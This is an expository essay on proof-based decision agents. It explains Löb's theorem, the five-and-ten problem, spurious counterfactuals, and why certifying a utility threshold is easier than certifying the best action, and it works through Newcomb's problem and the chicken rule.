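# Proof-based agents: why a guaranteed level of utility is easier to certify than the best action

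## What it means for a program to prove something about its own action

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual method is to list the actions, work out what would follow from each, and take the one with the best result. This method treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, as a chess player is separate from the board. It is harder to apply when the agent is a computer program running inside the world it is meant to affect, because the program's code determines which action it will take, and that action is itself a fact about the world.

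A proof-based agent is a program that searches for formal proofs about what follows from its own actions and acts on the proofs it finds. It can often prove that a certain action will secure at least a given level of utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is. Proving that no other action would have done better is much harder, partly for reasons of mathematical logic and partly because it is unclear what it means to ask about an action that the program does not take.

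The idea developed on the discussion site LessWrong. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, treats the universe as a larger program containing the algorithm, and picks the output whose logical consequences rank highest. This became updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai left one component unspecified, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would estimate the consequences. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, used a search for machine-checkable proofs as this component, building on a suggestion by Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented a cleaner version devised with Nesov. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, also began working on the subject. So many of its papers relied on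 Löb's theorem, published in 1955, that LaVictoire (2015) wrote lecture notes, *An Introduction to Löb’s Theorem in MIRI Research*, to explain why.

All of this work concerns idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, want a precise definition of a process that identifies the best available decision, and they grant that nobody could run such a process. They argue that someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. LaVictoire defends idealisation more modestly, on the grounds that deterministic agents in formal systems are easier to prove theorems about and that many of the results still hold with randomness and limits on computation. Slepnev (2010) described an agent that is in principle an ordinary computer program, but called it completely impractical because it has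 to enumerate every proof up to some length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step, to formalise the theory of programs that search for bounded proofs about one another.

### An agent inside its universe

U() is the universe's program and A() is the agent's. Both are deterministic and take no input. U() runs A() at one or more points and returns a utility, while A() returns an action. A() can read the source code of both programs. A program can contain a description of itself without paradox, using a standard programming technique called quining. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses quining to let an agent and a universe refer to each other.

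Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle in decision theory, makes a convenient example. A predictor has filled two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Slepnev models a perfect predictor by letting the universe run the agent's code twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. With action 1 for taking the single box and action 2 for taking both, the universe looks like this:

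```
U():
    big_box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, else 0
    if A() = 1:  return big_box
    if A() = 2:  return big_box + 1,000
```

These lines imply, regardless of how A() works, that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000.

A universe can also depend on the agent without calling A(), by calling another routine that always returns the same value. If the agent can prove the two routines equivalent, it can reason exactly as before. Dai wrote of logical consequences with this case in mind, because the agent's output has consequences for every program whose behaviour is logically tied to it, including programs that never call the agent.

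Since A() is deterministic and takes no input, the expression "A()" has a fixed value, just as "2 + 2" does. If the code returns 1, then "A() = 2" is a false statement of arithmetic, like "2 + 2 = 5". Demski and Garrabrant ask what it could mean for such an agent to choose an action better than the rest when it only ever takes one.

### The logical vocabulary

The agent needs a formal theory in which to write its proofs. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also express statements about programs, because a number can encode any string of symbols, including a program or a proof. When a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does. For example, PA proves that a correct sorting program turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

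A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. Logicians generally take PA to be both, but a consistent theory can be unsound. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the example of adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, Gödel's theorem below implies that the enlarged theory is also consistent, but it is unsound because the added axiom is false.

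Checking whether a list of formulas is a valid PA proof of a sentence P is a mechanical task, so PA can describe it. The sentence □P (read "box P") states that some number codes a PA proof of P. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes "PA proves P", which is a remark we make about PA from outside, from □P, which is a sentence of arithmetic that PA can use as a line in its own proofs. If ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA.

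An agent can look for proofs by checking every string of symbols up to some length, and that search always ends. Without a length limit, a search that has found nothing after a billion steps might still succeed later. Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 model avoids this problem with a *provability oracle*, an idealised device that correctly reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length. If PA is consistent, the oracle returns "no" for the sentence 0 = 1, whereas an unlimited search for a proof would run for ever.

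The *material conditional*, written P → Q, is the "if P then Q" of formal logic. It is false only when P is true and Q is false, so "3 is even → 2 + 2 = 5" is true because 3 is not even. The two halves do not need to be connected. People do not ordinarily use "if" this way, and much of the difficulty with proof-based agents comes from this difference.

### Two theorems about what a theory can prove about itself

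Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. The same is true of any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms can be listed mechanically.

Löb's theorem is more general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. Is such a sentence provable? Martin Löb answered three years later with a result about sentences of every kind:

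*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P, in which case □P → P follows trivially. This is surprising at first, because anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P for every P, since that only amounts to believing that what PA proves is true.

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- (D1) If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.
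- (D2) PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Put a proof of P → Q and a proof of P end to end, add Q as a last line, and the result is a proof of Q.
- (D3) PA proves □P → □□P. This is D1 carried out inside PA, and verifying it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, Gödel's device for self-reference. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S such that PA proves S equivalent to the statement that S has that property. Here the property is "if this sentence is provable, then P". The derivation, following *The Unprovability of Consistency*, assumes that PA proves □P → P. PA then proves each of these lines:

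1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → P), from 1.
3. □(S → (□S → P)), from 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → P), from 3 by D2.
5. □S → (□□S → □P), from 4 by D2.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □P, from 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □S → P, from 7 and 8.
10. S, from 1 and 9, because line 9 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □S, from 10 by D1.
12. P, from 9 and 11.

The assumption is first used at line 8. The earlier lines hold for any P and show that a proof of S would yield a proof of P. The assumption lets PA infer P from "P is provable", which gives line 9. Line 9 is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore P. The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists, but replacing "true" with "provable" makes it a theorem instead of a paradox.

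Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, because "not X" and "if X, then a falsehood" are logically equivalent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

By the same reasoning, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable, which matters a great deal for agents that search for proofs. Suppose PA proved ¬□Q for some sentence Q. Then PA would also prove □Q → Q, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. Löb's theorem would give a proof of Q, and D1 a proof of □Q, which contradicts ¬□Q. The result also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would establish the theory's consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot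 prove about itself. For example, PA cannot prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable, although it easily proves that 0 is not 1.

This limit applies to proofs of unrestricted length. PA can settle whether Q has a proof shorter than a thousand symbols by checking the finitely many candidates. But an agent that has found one proof about an action cannot prove, in its own theory, that no conflicting proof exists further along. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post ran into this when trying to work out why the agent could not use the post's own argument to predict itself. The argument requires that there be no further proofs about the two actions, which is true only if PA is consistent.

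### A lower bound and a maximum, written out

We can compare the two kinds of claim using this vocabulary. Let a be the action the agent takes, u the resulting utility, and t a number set in advance.

| | Threshold claim | Optimality claim |
|---|---|---|
| About the action taken | A() = a → U() ≥ t | U() = u |
| About every other action b | nothing | if A() returned b, U() would return at most u |

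The entry in the lower right corner is in English because it is not obvious how to write it in arithmetic. The natural attempt is A() = b → U() ≤ u. But A() does not return b, so the antecedent is false and the conditional is true whatever U() is. If an agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" is true, but so are "A() = 2 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000". Only the first gives the payoff we would expect from taking both boxes, but its truth value doesn't distinguish it from the other two. Soares and Fallenstein describe the missing piece as an account of how to construct an environment in which a deterministic part of it does something that it does not in fact do, and wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this existed.

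A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed that an agent can choose badly by relying on true conditionals. Suppose the universe returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent relies on an adviser that is almost certain of two statements: A() = 1 → U() = 1, and A() = 2 → U() = 5. The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than it would have received for action 1. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because the agent did not take action 1.

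Asking for provable conditionals instead of true ones helps in Newcomb's problem, where the sensible conditionals have short proofs from the code of U(). It does not solve the problem in general, because the silly conditionals about untaken actions are also provable when the universe is computable, as Slepnev observed in 2011. Researchers call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual when it assigns an action a low utility only because the agent does not take it.

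An outside observer can judge the agent by replacing A() in the universe with a different program, running U() again and comparing the results. Slepnev made this point in reply to a reader who wanted a standard for comparing agent designs. The agent cannot use this method as easily, because there may be no marked boundary between its own code and the rest of the universe. It also has to reason about U() as it is, with A() inside.

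### The basic guarantee

The threshold claim has none of these problems, and the reason is a short proof. A threshold certificate is a proof of "A() = a → U() ≥ t" for one action a and one number t. Consider an agent that takes an action a only after finding such a certificate for it, in a theory T. If T is sound, the agent receives at least t:

1. The agent has found a proof in T of A() = a → U() ≥ t.
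2. T is sound, so this conditional is true.
3. The agent now returns a, so A() = a is true.
4. From 2 and 3, U() ≥ t.

Someone who only reads the proof can't rule out that the conditional is true merely because A() returns something other than a. The agent rules this out in step 3 by returning a, which makes the antecedent true. If a material conditional and its antecedent are both true, so is its consequent, so a material conditional is enough to establish the consequent for the action the agent takes.

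Slepnev's first agent refines this principle by collecting every theorem of the form A() = a → U() = u that it can find within its length limit and taking the action with the largest u. Most of these theorems have false antecedents, but the one behind the agent's choice has a true one, so the agent receives the largest u on its list. A commenter noted that if the agent finds "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", this reasoning establishes that it will take action 2 and get 1,000, but does not establish in any similar sense that action 1 would have brought 5.

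We, the people analysing the agent, assume that T is sound. Duclaux and colleagues make the same assumption about their proof system, and it means that a successful search certifies that the statement is true. The agent cannot supply this assumption itself, because an agent reasoning in a system that contains PA cannot affirm that the system is sound, or even consistent. Weaver (2013) starts from this familiar fact in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. It does no harm in a single decision, because the agent needs only the certificate and never has to prove that its certificates are reliable in general. It becomes a serious problem when the agent must approve a successor that will act on proofs of its own, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

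For programs that halt, consistency is enough, provided T contains PA. Suppose that A() returns a and U() returns less than t. Both computations halt, so PA proves both results, which together refute the certificate. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the certificate. This argument can fail for an agent with a provability oracle, because the agent's output depends on the oracle's answers and PA may be unable to prove what they are. The guarantee then relies on soundness. One step of the main argument in Slepnev's 2011 post originally had "inconsistent" instead of "unsound", and the word was corrected after a reader noticed the error.

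The guarantee is also narrow, since it covers only the threshold t. Suppose a threshold agent faces Newcomb's problem with t = 500. Certificates exist for both actions, and if the search reaches the one for action 2 first, the agent takes both boxes and receives 1,000. This meets the threshold, but an agent that took the single box would have received 1,000,000.

If t = 2,000,000, no action pays that much, so a sound theory cannot give the agent a certificate it would act on, and the search finds nothing. The agent then takes the default action its programmer chose in advance. The guarantee does not cover this case, so an agent whose default is to take both boxes ends up with 1,000 without violating any of the four steps above. The same can happen when a good certificate exists but is one line longer than the search allows. Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 agent needs a proved utility for every action,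 and if one is missing, they instruct it to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

Suppose an agent with an oracle takes action a if a certificate for a exists, and otherwise takes a different action d. Proving in PA that A() = d requires proving that the certificate does not exist, but a consistent PA never proves that a sentence lacks a proof. So if the agent does default to d, PA cannot prove that it does. Neither the agent nor a predictor elsewhere in the universe can predict this default by reasoning only in PA.

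## An agent that compares five dollars with ten

A threshold agent needs a proof about only one action, whereas an agent that looks for the best action has to put a value on every action. The five-and-ten problem is the simplest case in which a proof-based agent goes wrong by valuing every action. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money.

The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. Someone who knows that they always choose the larger sum considers taking the $5. They reason that if they took it, it would have to be the larger sum, so they should take it. Nobody would accept this argument, but a formal agent that can prove things about its own code can reach the same conclusion by valid steps.

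The universe pays out whatever the agent picks up:

```
U():
    if A() = 5:   return 5
    if A() = 10:  return 10
```

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the agent a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of possible utilities in a fixed order. The agent goes down the list and records the first number for which it gets a proof:

```
A():
    for each action a:
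        for each utility u on the list for a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                record u for a, and go to the next action
    return the action with the highest recorded number
```

Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. Both lists are part of the agent's code, so PA can reason about them.

### How the agent talks itself into the five

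PA proves each of the following lines, which are adapted from Benson-Tilsen. The two starred lines depend on the order of search.

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U().
2. □(A() = 5 → U() = 5), from 1 by D1.
3. (*) The agent records 5 for the five.
4. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one action.
5. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a conditional with a refuted antecedent is provable.
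6. (*) □(A() = 5) → the agent records 0 for the ten.
7. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, from 3 and 6, because 5 is more than 0.
8. A() = 5, from 7 by Löb's theorem.

Lines 4 to 7 show only what would follow if PA could prove that the agent takes the five. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove it, and since PA is sound, the agent does take the five. By line 5, PA also proves "if I take the ten, I get 0". The sensible conditional, "if I take the ten, I get 10", is provable in PA too, but the agent stopped at 0 and never looked for a proof of it.

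The step from line 2 to line 3 goes from the existence of a certain proof to the agent acting on that proof rather than a rival. This is safe here because 5 comes first on the list for the five. Line 6 likewise needs 0 to come before 10 on the list for the ten, because if 10 came first, the agent would record 10 whatever else PA could prove.

The same reasoning does not prove A() = 10 with these lists. That derivation would need the agent to record 10 for the ten and, on the assumption that PA proves A() = 10, to record 0 for the five. For the ten, the agent checks 0 before 10, so PA could prove that it records 10 only by proving that "A() = 10 → U() = 0" has no proof, and a consistent theory cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. For the five, the agent records 5 before it reaches 0. The opposite derivation needs different lists, and a program has only one list for each action. If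 both derivations worked for the same program, PA would be inconsistent, as Benson-Tilsen points out.

Benson-Tilsen's general theorem implies that, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the five when the first number on the list for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first number on the list for the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

| List for the five starts with | List for the ten starts with | Recorded for the five | Recorded for the ten | Action taken |
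|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | five |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | ten |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | ten |

The agent in the last row also has a spurious counterfactual, since it has proved that taking the $5 would yield nothing, but it still takes the $10. People may do something similar. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who is about to take the $10 what would happen if they took the $5, and the person answers that they would have to be blind. This absurd prediction does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas the absurd prediction made by the agent in the first row concerns the better one.

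Everything this agent has proved is true. "If I take the five, I get 5" is true because the agent takes the five and gets 5. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true as a material conditional because the agent does not take the ten. The agent's mistake is to compare the two numbers, since the 5 is what it actually receives and the 0 reflects only the fact that it doesn't take the ten. Further thought does not correct this error, which Demski and Garrabrant call stable, because the agent's refusal of the ten makes the second conditional true.

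### A threshold agent with the same two bills

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that an agent avoids the problem if it only has to show that its utility exceeds a fixed number, such as 7. This works because the agent proves that if it takes an action, its utility will exceed 7, and it then makes the condition true by taking that action.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent considers the five first. It would take the five if it found a PA proof of "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 10". PA already proves that taking the five yields 5, so from such a proof it would follow in PA that the agent does not take the five. But the agent would take the five on finding the proof, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, then, no such proof exists. The agent moves on to the ten, proves from the code of U() that taking it yields at least 10, and gets 10.

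So this agent takes the five exactly when PA proves that it does not. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, cousin_it (2017) solves the same equation for an agent that acts if and only if PA proves that acting would achieve its goal. When acting would in fact defeat the goal, the agent acts only if PA is inconsistent.

If the agent checks the ten first, it takes the ten. PA can then prove A() = 10, and therefore also the vacuous certificate "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 10". This certificate is harmless because the agent has already returned the ten.

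With a threshold of 5, both bills qualify, and the agent takes whichever it checks first. If that is the five, it gets the same $5 as the agent that compared the two and chose wrongly. But this agent certified only that it would get at least 5, which required no belief about the ten.

Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is optimal, but Fallenstein shows that the problem can arise even when an agent compares its choice with only one alternative instead of looking for the maximum. A "meliorizer" has a built-in fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that some other action does better. Suppose the fallback is to take the ten. If the agent proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1", it takes the five, which makes the second conditional vacuously true.

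Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that searches for a proof of "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y" with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten if its time runs out. Let P be this sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the five, which makes both halves of P true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so P is provable by Löb's theorem, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

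A post titled *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent need not find a given provable sentence first. A proof that favours the ten might turn up earlier and end the search. This objection is fair against any argument about an agent that stops at the first pair of values it finds, and it is why the derivation above uses stars. It does not affect Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which keeps searching when a pair favours the ten. The post also finds it unsurprising that an agent does badly if it looks only for one particular sentence. Demski and Garrabrant partly concede this, since their agent needs a proof to take the five and takes the ten by default. If the agent instead accepts any pair of values and tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs follow from a few lines of code.

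### A valid proof from someone else

An agent that leaves the proof search to another program and only checks the result can still fail, even though proof checking is mechanical and reliable. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) gives such a case, to make precise a worry that Fallenstein first raised.

Here A takes a proof as its input, and a program Q supplies the proof. The universe pays 5 if A(Q()) = 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent accepts a proof only if it establishes, for some action a and utility u, that

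*A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u.*

This is the optimality claim written with material conditionals: if the agent returns a, it gets utility u, and if it returns anything else, it gets no more than u. If the agent is given a valid proof of such a sentence, it returns a. Otherwise, it chooses in some other way. Slepnev needs Q because a proof cannot be long enough to contain a statement about itself written out in full, but it can easily mention the short program that generates it.

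Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Q searches through all proofs in order until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. The first half of X is then true because the agent took action 1 and got 5, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X → X and therefore, by Löb's theorem, X. Q returns the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

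The agent required a proof that its action was optimal, and it got a valid one. Slepnev concludes that this type of agent cannot rely on just any source of correct mathematical arguments, because correct arguments can lead it to arbitrary actions.

This can happen by accident. Suppose a programmer adds a long computation to the branch of U() that pays 10. The natural proof that this branch is better becomes long because it has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof ignores the branch and stays about the same length. A search that saves time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the same search may lead the agent to the right action for a spurious reason.

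### Can the length of a proof expose a spurious conditional?

In the plain five-and-ten problem, the genuine conditionals follow directly from the code of U(), while the spurious one needs a longer proof that uses Löb's theorem. Scott Garrabrant conjectured at a MIRI workshop that this difference might be general. He proposed that if "φ → ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ → not ψ", then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. He left "much shorter" and "really" informal. Slepnev's universe with the long branch already gave some reason to doubt the conjecture.

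*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which the spurious conditional has a short proof and its rival has none at all:

```
U():
    if A() = 2:           return 5
    if PA is consistent:  return 10
    otherwise:            return 0

A():
    ask whether PA has a proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10"
    if it has, take action 1; if not, take action 2
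```

PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". In a slightly streamlined form, the argument assumes A() = 1 and continues inside PA:

1. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", because the agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds.
2. PA proves "A() = 1", because PA can verify that the search succeeds and read off what the agent does next.
3. PA proves "U() = 10", from 1 and 2.
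4. PA proves its own consistency, because U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent.
5. PA is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.
6. U() = 0, because that is what the universe pays for action 1 when PA is inconsistent.

PA has no proof of "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". Such a proof would have to rule out that PA is inconsistent, because if PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially and the payoff would be 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would receive 0, and even that PA would be inconsistent. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5.

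A threshold of 5 works here, because "A() = 2 → U() ≥ 5" follows from the code and the agent gets at least 5 when it acts on that statement. A threshold of 10 does not work, but for a different reason than before. PA could not certify a payoff of 10 even for a program that simply returned 1, because PA would have to prove its own consistency.

The example still works if the agent checks only proofs up to length n, because the length of the spurious proof grows like the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it returns 2. But every proof of this statement is longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and returned 1.

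The post traces the failure to the first step, which infers from the action that the search must have succeeded. This inference runs from effect to cause, because the search causes the action. It is logically valid, but it isn't the kind of reasoning we have in mind when we ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revises the idea by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises along with A() = 1. These premises contradict each other, so every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are shorter than others. U() = 10 can be proved in a few steps, whereas proving U() = 0 still requires Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer for the example, but a later update to the post reports a counterexample to the revised version too. Another post, *Counterfactual Induction*, uses counterfactuals based on proof length in a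 method for assigning values to logical statements.

### Why the question involves logical impossibilities

A standard way to avoid inferring causes from effects in causal reasoning is to draw a graph of what causes what, remove the arrows leading into the agent's action, set the action to the desired value and follow only its effects. This immediately gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* why it is not enough in general.

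The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two deterministic agents that know they are identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent's action causes the other's, so the causal method holds the opponent's chance of cooperating fixed at some p. Cooperating then yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so both agents defect whatever the value of p, and each gets 1. The calculation gives weight to outcomes in which the two agents act differently, which cannot happen because they are identical and deterministic.

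Benson-Tilsen mentions a similar shortcut, in which a proof-based agent searches for proofs about what other programs would earn in its place. This evaluates actions correctly when the payoff depends only on the action. But the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and to do that they have to reason about what follows from A() itself having one value or another.

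An agent that reasons in this way has to suppose something logically impossible, that its own deterministic algorithm returns something it does not return. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, "internet cryptography would collapse if P = NP" (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve) would still make sense even after someone proved that P ≠ NP. In formal logic, however, every counterpossible is true, sensible or not, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

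Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to supply the distinction. One is to extend the causal graph with a node for each algorithm, so that changing a node changes every copy of that algorithm. This requires a way to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, and an account of how a change to one logical fact affects others. It is already hard to represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

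The other way is proof search, which needs no graph because a proof about A() covers the agent wherever it occurs in the universe. But the search can find spurious proofs, which can make an action look too good as well as too bad. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses a proof search, working down from the best outcome, to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, it gets 3. If the search considers Med before High, it reports that Med is best.

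Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and how this would affect other logical statements. They are unsure whether the question is meaningful, or whether there is a satisfactory general method for answering it.

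## An agent that takes any action it proves it will not take

A conditional such as "if I take the ten, I get 0" becomes provable when the agent can prove that it does not take the ten. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the agent from proving this. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action without comparing utilities. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves.

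Nesov had an explicit version by about April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year Slepnev posed a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov saw that the rule gives a much cleaner result in that setting. The algorithm in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has three steps:

```
A():
    1. for each action a:
           if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
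    2. for each action a:
           find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
           if there is no such u, give up
    3. return the action with the highest u
```

If PA is sound, the agent never returns an action in step 1. The step matters only because its presence in the code limits what PA can prove about the agent. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the step to the standard proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts. That proof constructs a program that runs the supposed predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what the predictor predicts.

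### Newcomb's problem with the rule in place

Two lemmas show that in Newcomb's problem the agent takes action 1, the single box, and receives 1,000,000.

Lemma 1. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U() alone.

Lemma 2. PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". Since 42 is not 1,000,000, PA could use Lemma 1 to prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then return an action that PA had proved the agent does not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory cannot do. The same argument works for action 2.

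Step 2 therefore finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2 regardless of the search order, so step 3 returns action 1. By the same argument, the agent takes the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem.

Lemma 2 needs PA to be sound, because consistency is enough for the first action that step 1 checks but not for the second. If PA proved that the agent does not take the first action, it could also prove that this proof exists and therefore, given the agent's code, that the agent takes the action, which is a contradiction. To reach the same contradiction for the second action, PA would first have to prove that step 1 did not stop at the first action. This requires proving that no proof about the first action exists, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

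Commenters on the 2011 post worked out when this gap matters. Suppose the agent uses PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is a consistent but unsound theory. This theory proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that every sentence has a proof, including the sentence that the agent does not take the first action. It therefore proves that the agent finds that proof, takes the first action and stops, and so does not take the second. The agent finds the proof that it does not take the second action and takes that action, so the theory has proved a false statement even though it is consistent.

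### What the agent cannot prove about its own choice

Lemma 2 states that certain sentences have no proof, so PA cannot prove it. PA also cannot prove A() = 1, because it would then prove A() ≠ 2, and step 1 would return an action PA had ruled out. The agent cannot even prove, before it acts, that it will receive 1,000,000. PA proves that action 2 yields 1,000, so a proof of U() = 1,000,000 would again give a proof of A() ≠ 2.

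We can prove all of this in a theory stronger than PA, such as ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory), which proves that PA is sound. If the agent used ZFC instead of PA, it would choose equally well, but to prove that, we would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

The agent has a threshold certificate for its choice, "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000", and acting on it secures the million. It also has a proof that action 2 yields 1,000, but it cannot be sure that this second conditional is the sensible one, because PA cannot rule out that PA also proves "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000". The comparison in step 3 is reliable because of a fact about PA that the agent cannot prove. The agent therefore takes the best action but cannot certify that it is the best.

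A reader of the 2011 post suggested a gentler rule, under which the agent ignores any action it proves it will not take and chooses the best of the rest. Nesov replied that if PA proves that this agent takes some action, the agent will take it without considering whether the results are good. It would be working out what the laws of nature make it do instead of what it should do. The chicken rule does not remove any action from the comparison in this way.

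Philosophers had already argued that people should not use forecasts of their own choices when deliberating. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, discusses Isaac Levi's thesis that agents cannot know what they will choose while they are deliberating, and cannot rule out an option open to them. Gaifman derives this from the more general principle that the reasons for a choice must not refer to the making of that choice, unless the agent wants to signal something to someone else.

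In one of Gaifman's examples, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to a friend. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predictions, warns that the friend will probably not repay the loan and adds that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, she falsifies the second prediction, which worsens Cassandra's record and weakens the case for refusing. If she lends the money, Cassandra's record improves and the case for refusing gets stronger. Gaifman concludes that Eve should ignore the second prediction when deciding, and she then refuses to lend the money.

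Gaifman allows a forecast in one case, when someone has settled on their preferences and estimates and only has to compute a value. A friend who computes faster can then tell them the answer without incoherence, because they have already made the choice. This exception is hard to apply to a proof-based agent, because its whole decision is a computation. Nesov's rule prevents any forecast of the action within the agent's own theory, so it does not need to separate choosing from computing.

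### A version without an oracle

An ordinary program can use a limited form of the rule. Suppose both proofs in Lemma 1 have length at most L. If the agent searches proofs in order of length, it will have found both by the time it has checked every proof up to length L. If it had also found a proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 0" by then, combining this with the genuine proof would give a proof of A() ≠ 1 only slightly longer than 2L. Step 1 therefore only has to check proofs up to a little more than 2L. If PA is sound, step 1 finds no proof that the agent avoids an action, so step 2 cannot find a spurious conditional before the agent decides.

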